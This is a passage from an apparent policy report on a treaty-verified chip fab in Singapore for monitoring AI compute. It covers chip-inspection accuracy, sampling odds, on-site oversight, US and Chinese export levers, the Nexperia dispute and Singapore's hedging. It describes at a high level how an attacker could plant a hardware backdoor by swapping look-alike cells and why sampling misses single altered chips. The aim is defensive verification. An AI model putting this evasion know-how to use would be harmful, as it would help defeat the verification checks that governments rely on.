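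The researchers could not alter chips that already existed, so they altered the designs and looked for places where the chips and designs differed. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they found 37 of the 40 changes without knowing what or where they were. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. That rate is low, but people would have to check each alarm, and a sample of thousands of chips could produce hundreds of thousands.

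The study was a fair test of one kind of tampering, but it covered only the lowest layers, where the standard cells are. Inspectors would need more images to find a change confined to the wiring above. They would also need a design free of backdoors to compare against, since a backdoor already in the approved layout will match the chip.

Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the same images by comparing the positions of the small vertical connections in each cell. This better method detected every change in the 2023 test, including those at 28 nanometres. But they also found that other changes would have been harder to spot, because every cell library contained pairs of cells that do different jobs and look almost the same. The method could not tell apart the cells in five pairs at 28 nanometres, one pair at 40 and one at 90. The 65-nanometre library had no pairs that matched exactly.

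An attacker could exploit these pairs. In a simulated design, Dorschel and colleagues disabled a small processor's protection of its private memory by swapping only a few cells. They concluded that better microscopes would not fully solve the problem, because the cells look alike.

Designers can leave the look-alike cells out. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre processor increased its area, delay and power use by less than 0.05% each. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble anything that belonged in the design. The study covered only one cell library at each node, so the parties would have to repeat it for the exact process they chose. It also did not consider attackers who alter the doping.

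Inspection is easier at 40 nanometres and above, but in Singapore GlobalFoundries and VSMC mainly use those sizes for power, radio and analogue chips. The obvious choices for a processor are the 28- and 22-nanometre lines, where look-alike cells are probably more common. A restricted cell library at 28 nanometres may be the best compromise, unless a foundry agrees to offer an ordinary logic process at 40.

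### How many chips to inspect

Imaging destroys a chip, so inspectors can image only some of them, and the manufacturer must not be able to predict which ones. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a survey of ways to make secure chips verifiable, recommends a method called cut-and-choose, in which the manufacturer hands over a batch and the inspectors then randomly pick which chips to open.

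Suppose that inspectors select each chip with probability p. An altered chip escapes selection with probability 1 − p, so n altered chips all escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling about one device in 1,000. A batch of 1,000 altered chips would then have a 63% chance of discovery. (Their footnote describes the formula as the chance that none is sampled, but the 63% is the chance of catching at least one.)

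| Altered chips | Chance of catching at least one, sampling 1 in 1,000 | Chance of catching at least one, sampling 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | More than 99.9% |

The table's figures hold only if inspectors recognise every altered chip they open. If they recognise only half, the 63% chance falls to 39%. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that inspectors could save money by doing the most thorough imaging on only some of the sampled chips. If they imaged a tenth of the sample that way, the chance of this imaging finding any of 1,000 altered chips would fall to about 10%.

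Inspection time could force that compromise. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) say in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that the most thorough inspections take days to weeks per device. At a week per chip, a laboratory that handled one chip at a time would need about 96 years to inspect 5,000 chips, which is one in 1,000 of the illustrative order. Baker and colleagues suggest working on many chips and layers at once, or scanning only the most important part of the chip, such as the module that holds the keys. More equipment would shorten the wait but cost more.

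Sampling works well against an attacker who changes a mask, because the alteration appears in every chip made from that mask, or at least in every chip from one position on it. Opening a small number of chips should therefore be enough to find it. An attacker who used a false mask for only one wafer would produce about 2,400 altered chips, and a sample of one in 1,000 would have a 91% chance of including at least one of them.

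Sampling fails if the attacker needs only one altered chip. The chance of selecting it is 0.1%, and raising that to 95% would require destroying 95% of the chips. A single fake is also easier to introduce, because a worker could swap it in during packaging or transport without altering the production line.

How much this matters depends on the kind of cheating. An attacker hiding a training run on 10,000 accelerators might have to alter all 1,250 of the treaty chips that monitor them, and a sample of one in 1,000 chips would have a 71% chance of including at least one altered chip. But Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. Inspectors could be fairly confident that nobody had altered the chips on a large scale, but they couldn't rule out a single compromised chip.

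A test that doesn't destroy the chip could in principle be used on every chip. X-ray methods can produce a three-dimensional image, but Dorschel and colleagues note that they either need the beam from a particle accelerator or show too little detail. Thummala and colleagues propose measuring how much power a device draws while it performs a standard task. They trained software on measurements from normal microcontrollers to flag devices that behaved differently. This is fast enough to screen large numbers of chips, but they have only shown a proof of concept. The method also needs good chips to train on, so if every chip had the same backdoor, the software would treat it as normal.

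### Inspectors in the factory

Checking a sample of chips cannot rule out a single bad one, so the parties would also need the joint oversight that Aarne and Petrie propose, with inspectors from each bloc on site and machines locked to the approved design. Cameras would cover the facilities, and officials would check staff for ties to intelligence agencies. Chips would travel between sites in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.

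Each chip would go to one of several independent testing sites, chosen at random, so a manufacturer that had bribed one site could not be sure its altered chips would go there. Aarne and Petrie also want the parties to publish the procedures and invite experts, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat them. They argue that secrecy would not help much because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the procedures anyway.

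Chips would also be assigned to customers at random. Suppose 1,250 of the 5 million chips were altered and a data centre received 1,250 chips at random. On average it would get 0.3 altered ones, far too few to hide a training run. Random allocation is much weaker against spying. If half the chips went to the rival, a single altered chip would have an even chance of ending up where it was useful for spying.

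All of this would be difficult in a factory that also serves ordinary customers, because they give the foundry their complete layouts and expect it to keep them secret. Modern factories move wafers in closed boxes, so an inspector walking the floor would learn little about other products. The factory's computers would reveal more, because they record which machines processed each wafer and with what settings. The foundry could give inspectors only the records for treaty wafers, but then the inspectors would have to trust it not to leave anything out.

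The locks on the machines are even harder to combine with commercial work. On a shared machine, every switch to a commercial customer's chip would need the international body's approval, and a dispute between Washington and Beijing could stop the factory from filling ordinary orders. A foundry would be unlikely to accept this, so the treaty chip would probably need separate machines, despite the cost of leaving them idle.

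Even with separate machines, inspections could expose information about commercial customers' chips. To search for look-alike cells, inspectors need detailed pictures or drawings of the foundry's cell library. Commercial customers build their chips from the same library, so foreign governments would also learn which changes would be hardest to spot in those chips. The parties could avoid this by designing new cells for the treaty chip alone, but the foundry would have to decide whether to share the necessary design rules and transistor data with engineers from both countries.

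## Which foreign suppliers and laws could stop a factory in Singapore?

The United States could stop a chip factory in Singapore within days or weeks by making American companies withdraw their engineers, spare parts and software. It could also block shipments of finished chips to China, because its export law can cover almost any chip made with American tools. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan have narrower powers over particular machines, materials and companies. China's mineral controls would probably take months to affect a mature-node factory, but China can act faster against a company that makes or sells products there.

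### What a fab has to import

A foundry in Singapore depends on foreign companies for nearly everything that goes into its chips. The table lists the main sources. Its times are rough estimates because foundries rarely publish how much stock they hold.

| Input | Main supplier countries | Effect if supplies stop |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print patterns on the wafer | Netherlands, Japan | Existing machines keep working, but a new line has to wait |
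| Machines that etch, coat and measure wafers | United States, Japan | Existing machines keep working, but a new line has to wait |
| Spare parts and service | The countries that supply the machines | Trouble within days or weeks |
| Chip-design software | United States | New designs stop, but the factory can go on making a finished design |
| Blank wafers | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | Shortage within weeks or months |
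| Photoresist (a light-sensitive coating) and other chemicals | Mainly Japan | Shortage within weeks or months |
| Neon, helium and other gases | United States, Qatar, Ukraine, China | Shortage within weeks or months |
| Gallium, germanium, rare earths, tungsten | China | Usually months, as other suppliers run short |

Several foreign toolmakers assemble equipment in Singapore, but this gives Singapore's government little control over the equipment. The companies are based elsewhere, and US export law can apply to a machine built in Singapore from American technology.

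Lithography machines would be the hardest equipment to buy for a new line. Factories working at about 40 nanometres and below generally use immersion machines, in which a film of water under the lens sharpens the pattern. According to a footnote in the export regulations of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Japan added these machines to its control list for all regions in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. A new treaty fab in Singapore might therefore need Dutch or Japanese permission to buy one. A contract with UMC or GlobalFoundries would avoid this problem because both already own such machines.

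A factory can also depend on a single company for a material. PolicyRisk, a website that compiles risks from company filings, reports that GlobalFoundries bought about 71% of its silicon-on-insulator wafers from one supplier in 2025 and would need a long time to replace that supplier. These wafers have a buried insulating layer that suits radio chips. A 28-nanometre logic chip does not normally need them, so a treaty chip could probably avoid this dependence.

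Shortages that develop slowly would threaten treaty chip production less than they threaten a commercial foundry. Even a small production line could finish the illustrative order of 5 million chips in about two months, perhaps before it ran out of chemicals. But the treaty would require replacement chips and chips for new data centres for years, so a long embargo would still be a threat.

### What could stop it within days

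Chip-making machines need constant attention, so engineers from the companies that built them often work inside the fab, replacing worn parts, adjusting settings and diagnosing faults. If these engineers leave, the foundry's own staff can keep production going with the parts already in the building, but more wafers will fail as machines break down or drift out of adjustment.

The United States has used this weakness against Chinese factories. In October 2018 it put Fujian Jinhua, a new memory-chip maker, on the Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending US-controlled goods to listed organisations without a licence. American toolmakers pulled out their engineers within days, and the factory stalled before it reached mass production. In October 2022 the United States restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, and toolmakers withdrew staff from the memory-chip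 maker YMTC.

Access to chip-design software can end just as abruptly. In May 2025 the US government told the main suppliers to halt sales to China, then lifted the restriction in early July. A similar order against Singapore would do the most damage while engineers were still designing the treaty chip. Once the design was finished, the foundry would need the software mainly to prepare new masks or correct a flaw.

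The US government has never done anything like this to a large foundry in Singapore. American companies buy chips from all three foundries, so action against a whole factory would hurt them too. A separate treaty line would be easier to inspect, but the US could also shut it down with much less harm to American companies, because the line would have few or no commercial customers.

The US has already sanctioned some smaller Singaporean companies. Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *Counterpoint Southeast Asia #12* (2024) notes that the Entity List includes several Singapore-based firms with links to China's chip industry, among them an affiliate of the circuit-board maker Corad Technology. It treats US restrictions on chip-making equipment as an outside force over which Singapore has little or no control. SSIA, Singapore's semiconductor industry association, reports that US export controls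 have overtaken tariffs as the region's main business challenge.

### How US law follows a chip to China

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or tools. It is really a family of rules, which BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out in a table. Take a 28-nanometre treaty chip that UMC makes in Singapore for a network tap in a Chinese data centre. An export lawyer would work through four steps:

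1. **How the factory made the chip.** The chip meets this test if it is the direct product of certain listed technology or software that is under US control. It also meets the test if the factory used an essential machine that came from listed American technology, wherever the machine's maker built it. Testing equipment counts, so a single machine can be enough. Singapore's large foundries almost certainly meet this test.
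2. **What the chip is.** Some of the rules cover only particular products, such as advanced AI chips. Others cover any item, including an unfinished wafer.
3. **Where the chip is going and who will use it.** Depending on the rule, the destination, the buyer or the intended use can bring the chip under US law. For most of the rules, the seller must know the relevant fact, and US law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge.
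4. **Whether the sale needs a licence.** Falling under US law is not the same as being banned. The lawyer still has to check the licence requirement and any exceptions.

Two groups of these rules could apply to the treaty chip, and neither has a node limit. The Entity List rules cover any item that certain named companies buy, use or build into their equipment. One of those companies is Huawei, a leading Chinese supplier of AI accelerators. UMC would probably need a US licence to supply a chip for a tap that Huawei was going to build or buy.

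The supercomputer rule is broader because it covers any item that the seller knows will go into a supercomputer in China, or into equipment for one, whichever companies are involved. Under US regulations, a system that fits in about 1,180 cubic metres counts as a supercomputer if it reaches 200 petaflops (200 million billion calculations a second) at the common 32-bit precision. Roughly 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators reach that speed. Many of the Chinese data centres that a treaty would monitor would probably qualify, so the treaty chips for them would need a licence even though they would be simple devices made on an old process.

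Other US rules would probably not apply. The advanced computing rule covers powerful AI chips and certain related products, and a treaty chip should be far too slow to fall under it. The national security rule covers only products on a national-security list. A chip that encrypts data could be on that list, but one that only hashes and signs data probably would not be. Another rule covers chip-making machines for named companies or for advanced factories in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, so it would not normally affect a mature fab in Singapore.

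The November 2026 rule that requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore also has little effect on mature-node production. Its changes for foundries concern advanced-node logic chips, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule could still inconvenience a treaty fab, because a Singaporean laboratory that wanted to test treaty chips beside real AI accelerators might need a licence to import the accelerators. In the same document, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system.

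These rules can change quickly. BIS filed the November rule on the 16th, and it took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The public could comment only afterwards. BIS can also tell an individual company that a foreign-made item falls under US law and needs a licence. It can do this orally if it confirms the notice in writing within two working days. Even if no current rule covered the treaty chip, the US government could probably bring it under export controls in less than a week.

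The Affiliates Rule would also matter if the treaty's parties owned the fab together. It would extend the restrictions on listed companies to foreign companies in which they hold at least 50%. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that stakes held by different listed companies are added together, so 30% and 20% would be enough. If a treaty fab were half American and half owned by a listed Chinese company such as SMIC, it would face the same restrictions. The rule is suspended until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

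A treaty could require the United States to issue a standing licence for treaty chips, but American officials could still withdraw it in a crisis. China has no comparable way to stop chips going from Singapore to the United States, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to object to the imbalance.

### The governments behind the foundries

The United States can give orders to GlobalFoundries because the company is headquartered there. The Singapore subsidiary is subject to Singaporean law, but its parent chooses its managers and controls its technology. In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined GlobalFoundries US$500,000 for sending wafers worth about US$17 million to an affiliate of SMIC without a licence. The company had reported the shipments itself, which suggests it would rather comply with US law than test its limits.

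American funding adds to this influence. In September 2026 the US Department of Commerce signed an award of up to US$375 million for research at GlobalFoundries, including work on a secure foundry for quantum computers (*Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries*, 2026). Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, listed as the controlling shareholder in Morningstar's *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Inc*, could replace the company's directors but could not exempt them from US law.

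Taiwan's government reviews large overseas investments by Taiwanese companies, including UMC and Vanguard, which owns most of VSMC. It also restricts the transfer of chip technology to mainland China. Its list of specially protected technologies covers chip-making at 14 nanometres and below, which excludes the processes that UMC and VSMC use in Singapore. But Chinese inspectors at a treaty fab would need to study how the process works, and Taiwanese officials might regard that as a transfer of technology to China and forbid it, even if Singapore had agreed to it.

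Taiwan has stopped a UMC project before. UMC was developing memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company, when the United States put Jinhua on the Entity List. The Taiwanese government told UMC to suspend the work, and UMC did so within days. UMC later pleaded guilty in an American court to stealing trade secrets from Micron in connection with the project and paid a US$60 million fine. The case was hard for UMC to ignore because it had American customers and shares trading in New York.

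The Netherlands has less power over VSMC, since NXP is the minority partner. It could restrict exports from NXP's Dutch operations or, in an emergency, intervene in the parent company. Either step might disrupt VSMC's plans and orders, but Vanguard would still have majority control and TSMC would still supply the process technology. The Dutch government probably has more influence over a treaty fab through its control of lithography exports than through its authority over NXP.

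### China's minerals and customers

China dominates the supply of several metals that chip companies use. It has required licences for exports of gallium and germanium since 2023, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States. China has suspended that ban until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The trade deal behind the suspension also provided for general licences covering gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite for American users and their suppliers around the world, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026).

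A mature-node logic chip needs little gallium or germanium. Manufacturers use gallium mainly in chips that are not based on silicon, such as some radio and power devices. Some 28-nanometre processes add small amounts of germanium to the transistors to make them faster. A Chinese embargo on selling these metals to Singapore would do more harm to companies making other kinds of chips.

Chip factories depend on rare earths mainly through their machines. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching chambers with a compound of yttrium to protect them from the plasma that cuts the wafer, and the machines' motors contain rare-earth magnets. If China cut supplies, toolmakers in the United States and Japan would run short first. Singapore's foundries would be affected later, when replacement parts arrived late or not at all.

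China has required export licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium, since April 2025. In October 2025 it announced controls on five more and on some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares the rule on foreign-made goods with the long-standing US approach to chips. If that rule took effect, a company in Singapore might need Chinese permission to send covered goods to a third country. But the announcement's special checks on chip-making concerned logic chips at 14 nanometres and below, so a mature-node fab would have faced less scrutiny.

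After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The US suspension of its Affiliates Rule ends the same day. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the two suspensions as an exchange. As of early December 2026, both governments could therefore bring back controls within weeks, affecting Singapore's foundries for reasons unrelated to Singapore.

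Chinese customers could also take their orders elsewhere, since SMIC and other Chinese foundries offer many of the same mature nodes. This threat is weak while Singapore's factories are as full as they are now, but would be stronger in a slump. In 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, but Micron kept investing in Singapore.

UMC may be Beijing's best target among the foundry companies because it has factories in Xiamen and Suzhou. Chinese officials could delay permits or start investigations there to influence what UMC does in Singapore. NXP also sells many of its chips in China. GlobalFoundries has no factory in mainland China, so its operations there are less exposed.

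### The Nexperia dispute

The dispute over Nexperia shows how quickly governments can split a maker of simple chips. Nexperia, a former part of NXP based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, makes basic components for cars and consumer electronics. Much of its wafer production is in Europe, but about 70% of its shipments used to come from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019.

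The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. On 30 September 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia as Wingtech's subsidiary. The same day, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself the power to block major decisions at Nexperia. Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages* reports that the government cited "serious governance shortcomings" and a threat to important technology in Europe. A Dutch court then suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and took away most of Wingtech's voting rights.

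China responded within days by banning exports of Nexperia's chips from the country. Carmakers soon ran short, because chips whose production had begun in Europe were stuck in Dongguan. Nexperia's Dutch side later stopped sending wafers to the plant, so the Chinese side had to look for other suppliers. In November 2025, China allowed exports again and the Netherlands suspended its order. The shortage eased, but The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* described the company in November 2026 as still fractured along national lines.

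The court's measures against Wingtech remain in force, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026). Cybernews reported that the Dutch government had returned control to China, but that was true only of the government's own, separate order.

Wingtech and Nexperia are now suing each other in China and the Netherlands. In August 2026 a Chinese court froze assets worth about US$321 million in Wingtech's case against Nexperia companies and managers. On 2 November a court in Dongguan barred several of the defendants from selling shares, assets or intellectual property. The next day Nexperia said it was suing Wingtech and Zhang in the Netherlands, and Wingtech put the claim at US$2 billion. Wingtech is separately seeking US$8 billion from the Dutch government.

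On 11 November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said the ruling had no legal effect in China and promised to appeal, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Court-appointed officials are now looking for outside investors in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech accuses them of planning to separate the Chinese business from the rest, which they deny.

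A treaty fab would be in a different position, since no Chinese company owns the Singaporean foundries and China and the United States would both have agreed to the project. But the Nexperia dispute is a strong argument for packaging the chips in Singapore too. China could act so quickly because most of Nexperia's products had to pass through a Chinese plant. If treaty chips went to China or the United States for packaging, that country could stop them just as quickly.

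Conflicting orders like these could also arise in Singapore. A Singaporean court could order a foundry to keep making treaty chips while an American or Taiwanese authority ordered its parent company to stop, and the managers would have to disobey one of them.

### Who could use each lever

| Lever | Who holds it | How fast it works | Is Singapore's consent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing engineers, spare parts and software | Mainly the United States; the Netherlands and Japan for their own companies | Days for engineers and software; weeks for parts | No |
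| Requiring a licence for treaty chips bound for China | United States | Days | No |
| Refusing to license a new lithography machine | Netherlands, Japan | Months; delays a new line but leaves existing machines running | No |
| Ordering GlobalFoundries' parent company to stop | United States | Days to weeks | No, though Singaporean law still governs the local subsidiary |
| Forbidding UMC or Vanguard to share technology with Chinese inspectors | Taiwan | Days to weeks | No |
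| Intervening in NXP | Netherlands | Days to issue an order; probably months to affect VSMC | No |
| Cutting off gallium, germanium or rare earths | China | Usually months | No |
| Putting pressure on UMC's factories or NXP's sales in China | China | Days to months | No |
| Moving orders to other foundries | Chinese customers, possibly on government advice | Months; weak while Singapore's factories are full | No |
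| Blocking chips sent abroad for packaging | The country where the packaging plant is | Days | No, but Singapore could insist on local packaging |
| Taking machines out of Singapore | The foundry's owner, under pressure from its home government | Months | In practice yes, because Singapore could stop them at the border |

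## How does Singapore balance the United States and China?

Singapore cannot stop foreign governments from cutting off its chip factories, so it tries to be useful enough to both the United States and China that neither wants to. It buys American weapons and lets American forces use its bases, while its companies trade with China and invest heavily there. This policy has helped make Singapore a convenient place for rivals to meet. But its military ties with Washington are far closer than those with Beijing, and in December 2025 it signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration. China would have to be comfortable with Singapore's American military ties and the declaration before it relied on treaty chips made there.

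### What hedging means

Singapore engages closely with China and also helps the United States keep forces in the region as a counterweight to Chinese power. Lee (2024), in *The Domestic Determinants of Hedging in Singapore’s Foreign Policy*, reports that most scholars consider Singapore a typical case of hedging, which means keeping useful ties with two rival powers without fully aligning with either.

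Singapore hedges by working closely with both the United States and China. This differs from neutrality, because a neutral state stays out of other countries' wars and does not let either side operate from its territory. Singapore let American forces use its facilities on their way to Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001. Hedging also differs from non-alignment, which means staying out of rival military blocs. Singapore belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, but a country can be non-aligned while keeping its distance from both powers.

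Singapore and the United States have no treaty committing them to defend each other. In 2003 Singapore turned down an American offer to make it a "major non-NATO ally", a status that brings military privileges but no promise of defence. Lee says Singapore refused because it did not want to antagonise China or its own Muslim-majority neighbours. The two countries still cooperate so closely that Tim Huxley, a defence scholar, called their relationship a "quasi-alliance".

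International law sets out a neutral state's duties, so other governments know roughly what to expect from it in a war, whereas hedging is a policy that Singapore's government can adjust as circumstances change. Lee also criticises hedging for sending mixed signals that leave other governments unsure of a state's intentions. This ambiguity helps Singapore stay friends with both powers, but the parties to a treaty would want to know in advance what Singapore would do if one of them told it to close the fab.

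*Threading the Needle* (Liow 2026) presents Singapore's refusal to take sides more as an expression of sovereignty than as a hedging strategy. Liow quotes Teo Chee Hean, then a senior minister, saying that Singapore does not choose sides but does "choose principles". Singapore has disagreed with both powers on that basis, for example by condemning the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 and supporting a 2016 ruling against China's claims in the South China Sea. A host that took this approach would apply the treaty's text even when the result displeased one side, which is more useful than trying to give each side half of what it wants.

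### Survival and domestic politics

The usual explanation for Singapore's hedging is survival. Neorealists, who think states respond mainly to the distribution of power around them, expect a small country with no natural resources to seek protection wherever it can. S. Rajaratnam, Singapore's first foreign minister, said the main task of its foreign policy was to keep the country prosperous and at peace in a dangerous region. If survival explains the hedging, any competent government of Singapore would behave in much the same way.

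Lee argues that hedging also helps the People's Action Party (PAP), which has governed Singapore since before independence, to stay in power. Cooperation with the two powers brings trade, jobs and security, and citizens support the government for delivering them. Political scientists call this specific support. Standing up to a great power earns diffuse support, a broader loyalty that rests on patriotism and shared principles.

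Relations with China matter especially in domestic politics because about three-quarters of Singaporeans are ethnic Chinese. After independence, the government promoted English and relied on foreign multinationals for growth, which left many Chinese-educated citizens feeling marginalised. A recession in 1985 and lost seats in the 1984 and 1991 elections led the PAP to court these voters and help local businesses expand into China. Several of Singapore's large banks and property companies now have substantial operations there. But ministers stress the country's independence at Chinese community events, and in a 2022 speech in Mandarin, the prime minister warned against foreign influence.

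This is good evidence that the PAP uses foreign policy to win support, but weaker evidence that domestic politics causes the hedging. The same decisions would make sense if Singapore's survival were the only goal. Lee partly acknowledges this, and notes that foreign affairs do not feature prominently in election campaigns. A better test would be a case in which the safest foreign policy was unpopular at home.

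If Lee is right, a public threat against a treaty fab might work less well than a private one. A government that had promised to protect foreign inspectors would look weak to its own citizens if it expelled them after a public ultimatum. It could more easily give way to a private request, especially if it could present the result as a technical problem, such as a delayed work permit. The treaty's parties could reduce this risk by requiring Singapore to publish every refusal of access and the reason for it.

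### The ties compared

| Area | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military access | Use of air and naval bases, rotating deployments of ships and aircraft, and logistical support | Defence exchanges under a 2008 agreement, but no comparable access |
| Arms and training | Main source of Singapore's military hardware; more than 1,000 Singaporean personnel train or study there each year | Not a major supplier; far less cooperation |
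| Trade | Third-largest trading partner as of 2024; American surplus of just under US$40 billion in 2025 | Largest trading partner from 2013 to 2024 |
| Investment | More than US$467 billion invested in Singapore, the largest total of any country | Singapore has been China's largest foreign investor since 2013; Chinese direct investment in Singapore is much smaller than American |
| Cybersecurity | Three agreements after a 2021 visit by the US vice-president, and a regular dialogue | No comparable cooperation as of April 2026 |

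Singapore leans most towards the United States in defence. A 1990 agreement, extended in 2019, gives American forces access to Singapore's bases. Singapore emphasises that these forces are visitors without a permanent base, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that the two countries also exchange intelligence. Singapore has bought American F-15SG and F-35B fighters, Apache helicopters and guided munitions, so its armed forces rely on American parts and support, much as its chip factories do. Several Pentagon research agencies have offices in the country, according to an essay by Lee for the US Institute of Peace.

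Chinese officials would probably consider Singapore's security ties with the United States when assessing the security of a treaty fab. They might worry that Singaporean security staff would share information about Chinese inspectors with American colleagues, or that American agents could get near the factory more easily than Chinese ones. Joint guards and inspectors could reduce these risks, but Singapore's security services would still be cooperating with the United States.

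China has nevertheless done business with Singapore on these terms for more than three decades. The two countries established diplomatic relations in October 1990, the same year Singapore signed its agreement on American access. Their government-backed projects in China include an industrial park in Suzhou, begun in 1994, and an eco-city in Tianjin, begun in 2008. Beijing is evidently willing to trade and invest without requiring Singapore to keep an equal distance from both powers. A treaty chip is a harder case, because China would depend on it to detect American cheating.

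Singapore's economic ties with the two countries are closer to balanced, but they work differently. Liow reports that American companies have invested more in Singapore than in China, Japan and South Korea combined, and that nearly 6,000 of them have a presence there. These investments give Washington influence, but they also give American companies a reason to oppose measures that would damage Singapore. China's influence comes from trade and its power over Singaporean businesses on the mainland. Ng Chee Khern writes in *What the great powers demand of Singapore* that China was the largest trading partner from 2013 to 2024, which implies that another partner has since overtaken it.

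American law also influences technology choices that Singapore appears to make freely. Huawei bid to supply the country's main 5G network, but Ericsson and Nokia won the contracts. Singapore never formally banned Huawei, which still supplies other equipment and cloud technology there. Liow attributes the reservations about using Huawei in the core network to fear that new US restrictions could cripple the system. A treaty fab might avoid Chinese machines or software for the same reason, even if Chinese negotiators wanted some on the production line as a safeguard.

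### Pax Silica

Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, along with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States (Ng Wei Kai, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*). The signatories agreed to cooperate on the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and software. They also wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure customers.

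The wording on security matters most for a treaty fab. In the text reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories recognise the importance of coordinating enforcement to protect sensitive technologies from "countries or entities of concern". The text does not name China, but US law uses similar phrases for a group of countries that includes it. A milder copy on the Lithuanian government's website refers to cooperation on enforcement instead of coordination, and the same sentence does not mention countries of concern. Which version Singapore signed is unclear. Under the stronger version, American officials could more easily object to Chinese inspectors studying a chip-making process in Singapore.

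Neither version legally binds Singapore. Its Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2025), called the declaration non-binding two days after the signing. Singapore had sent a senior civil servant, Chng Kai Fong, rather than a minister. In January MDDI (2026) told parliament that taking part fit Singapore's policy of working with international partners for mutual benefit. The government pointed to opportunities in advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. Atreyi Kankanhalli, a computing professor interviewed in Ang (2025), *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, suggested membership would also offer some protection from supply shocks and give access to new AI technology.

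That access has proved unreliable. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). A Pax Silica event took place in Washington the same month. A State Department representative said that protecting critical technologies and ensuring American dominance were compatible, and that the coalition was built on that understanding.

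In November Singapore went further and joined the United States and eight other Pax Silica partners in the San Francisco Declaration. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and called for coordinated action against economic coercion, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The State Department announced the declaration on 15 November. The next day Washington announced the licence rule for advanced AI chips, with no exemption for Singapore. It justified the rule by a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in Singapore and the other four countries.

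### Beijing's response

China has criticised the American approach, but its public statements on these agreements have not singled out Singapore. When a reporter asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines and forming exclusive groups. Her colleague Lin Jian had said in August that countries were free to choose their partners and that nobody should force them to take sides (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*).

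China has also set up its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia and three other Southeast Asian states, founded it on 16 July 2026. MDDI (2026) confirmed in a parliamentary reply on 9 September that Singapore had been invited to join. The minister, Josephine Teo, said that Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its other engagements with China and its wider work on AI. She gave no date for a decision.

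Singapore may find it difficult to decide whether to join WAICO, the China-led AI group. *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an August Reuters report that Washington was preparing to warn about a dozen countries that joining WAICO would exclude them from Pax Silica. But Kazakhstan participates in both groups, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, which counted 26 signatories to Pax Silica and 37 members of WAICO after the November summit.

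### Does Pax Silica compromise Singapore as a host?

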